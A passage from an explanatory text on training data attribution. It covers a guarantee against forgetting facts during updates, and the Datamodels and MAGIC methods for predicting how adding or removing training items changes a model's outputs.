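Here a is roughly the lowest margin during one trial run, and R bounds the effect of changes in the margin's sensitivity during training. V measures the random variation from training, and c is the largest effect that randomness in a single step can have. With a = 1.0, R = 0.4, V = 0.04 and c = 0.05, the limit is about 2.7%. If R is as large as a, the formula gives no guarantee.

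The limit was below 5% for 24% of the facts that survived the trial run, and the models forgot none of them in 34,256 checks. Ignoring R extended the guarantee to 81% of facts, but it then failed in 14 of 112 test conditions. The proof covers only the linear model, so the evidence for real models comes from these checks, which used updates of 40 or 80 steps. For a 40-step update, the measurements take about as much compute as 38 runs of the update, so they make sense only for someone who will repeat the same update many times.

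### Predicting an output from the training items

A related line of research fixes one test example and predicts how a model's output on it depends on which items were in the training data. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a linear formula:

predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the training set includes the corresponding item and 0 if it doesn't. The output is again the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. If θ₀ is 0.5 and three items have weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, training on all three gives a predicted margin of 1.2, and leaving out the first lowers it to 0.4.

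Estimating the weights takes a huge number of training runs. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths. They could use the same runs to estimate the weights for every test image, and the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of models trained on new random subsets. Training a model on half the data took 17 seconds, but so many runs would be impractical for a large language model.

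Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predicted how removing a group of training examples would change a model's output without retraining the model for each group. Their method works backward through one training run to calculate how the output would respond to a small change in each example's weight, then adds up these effects for the group. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B on instructions, the predicted and actual losses on MMLU questions had a correlation of 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing.

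Predictions get worse as more data is removed, because the effects no longer add together. The method keeps the random seed and data order fixed, so it predicts how one particular run would have changed, without the randomness that limits most other forecasts. In principle, it could help a developer find the new training items that made a particular answer go wrong, but it was tested only on data removed at random.

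Each test example takes as much compute as three to five training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the compute needed by measuring weighted combinations of many test examples in each backward pass. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model and predicted what its loss on 500 examples would be if 1% of the fine-tuning data were removed. The average correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.995 with a separate pass for every example, 0.55 with 100 combined passes, and 0.39 with 50.
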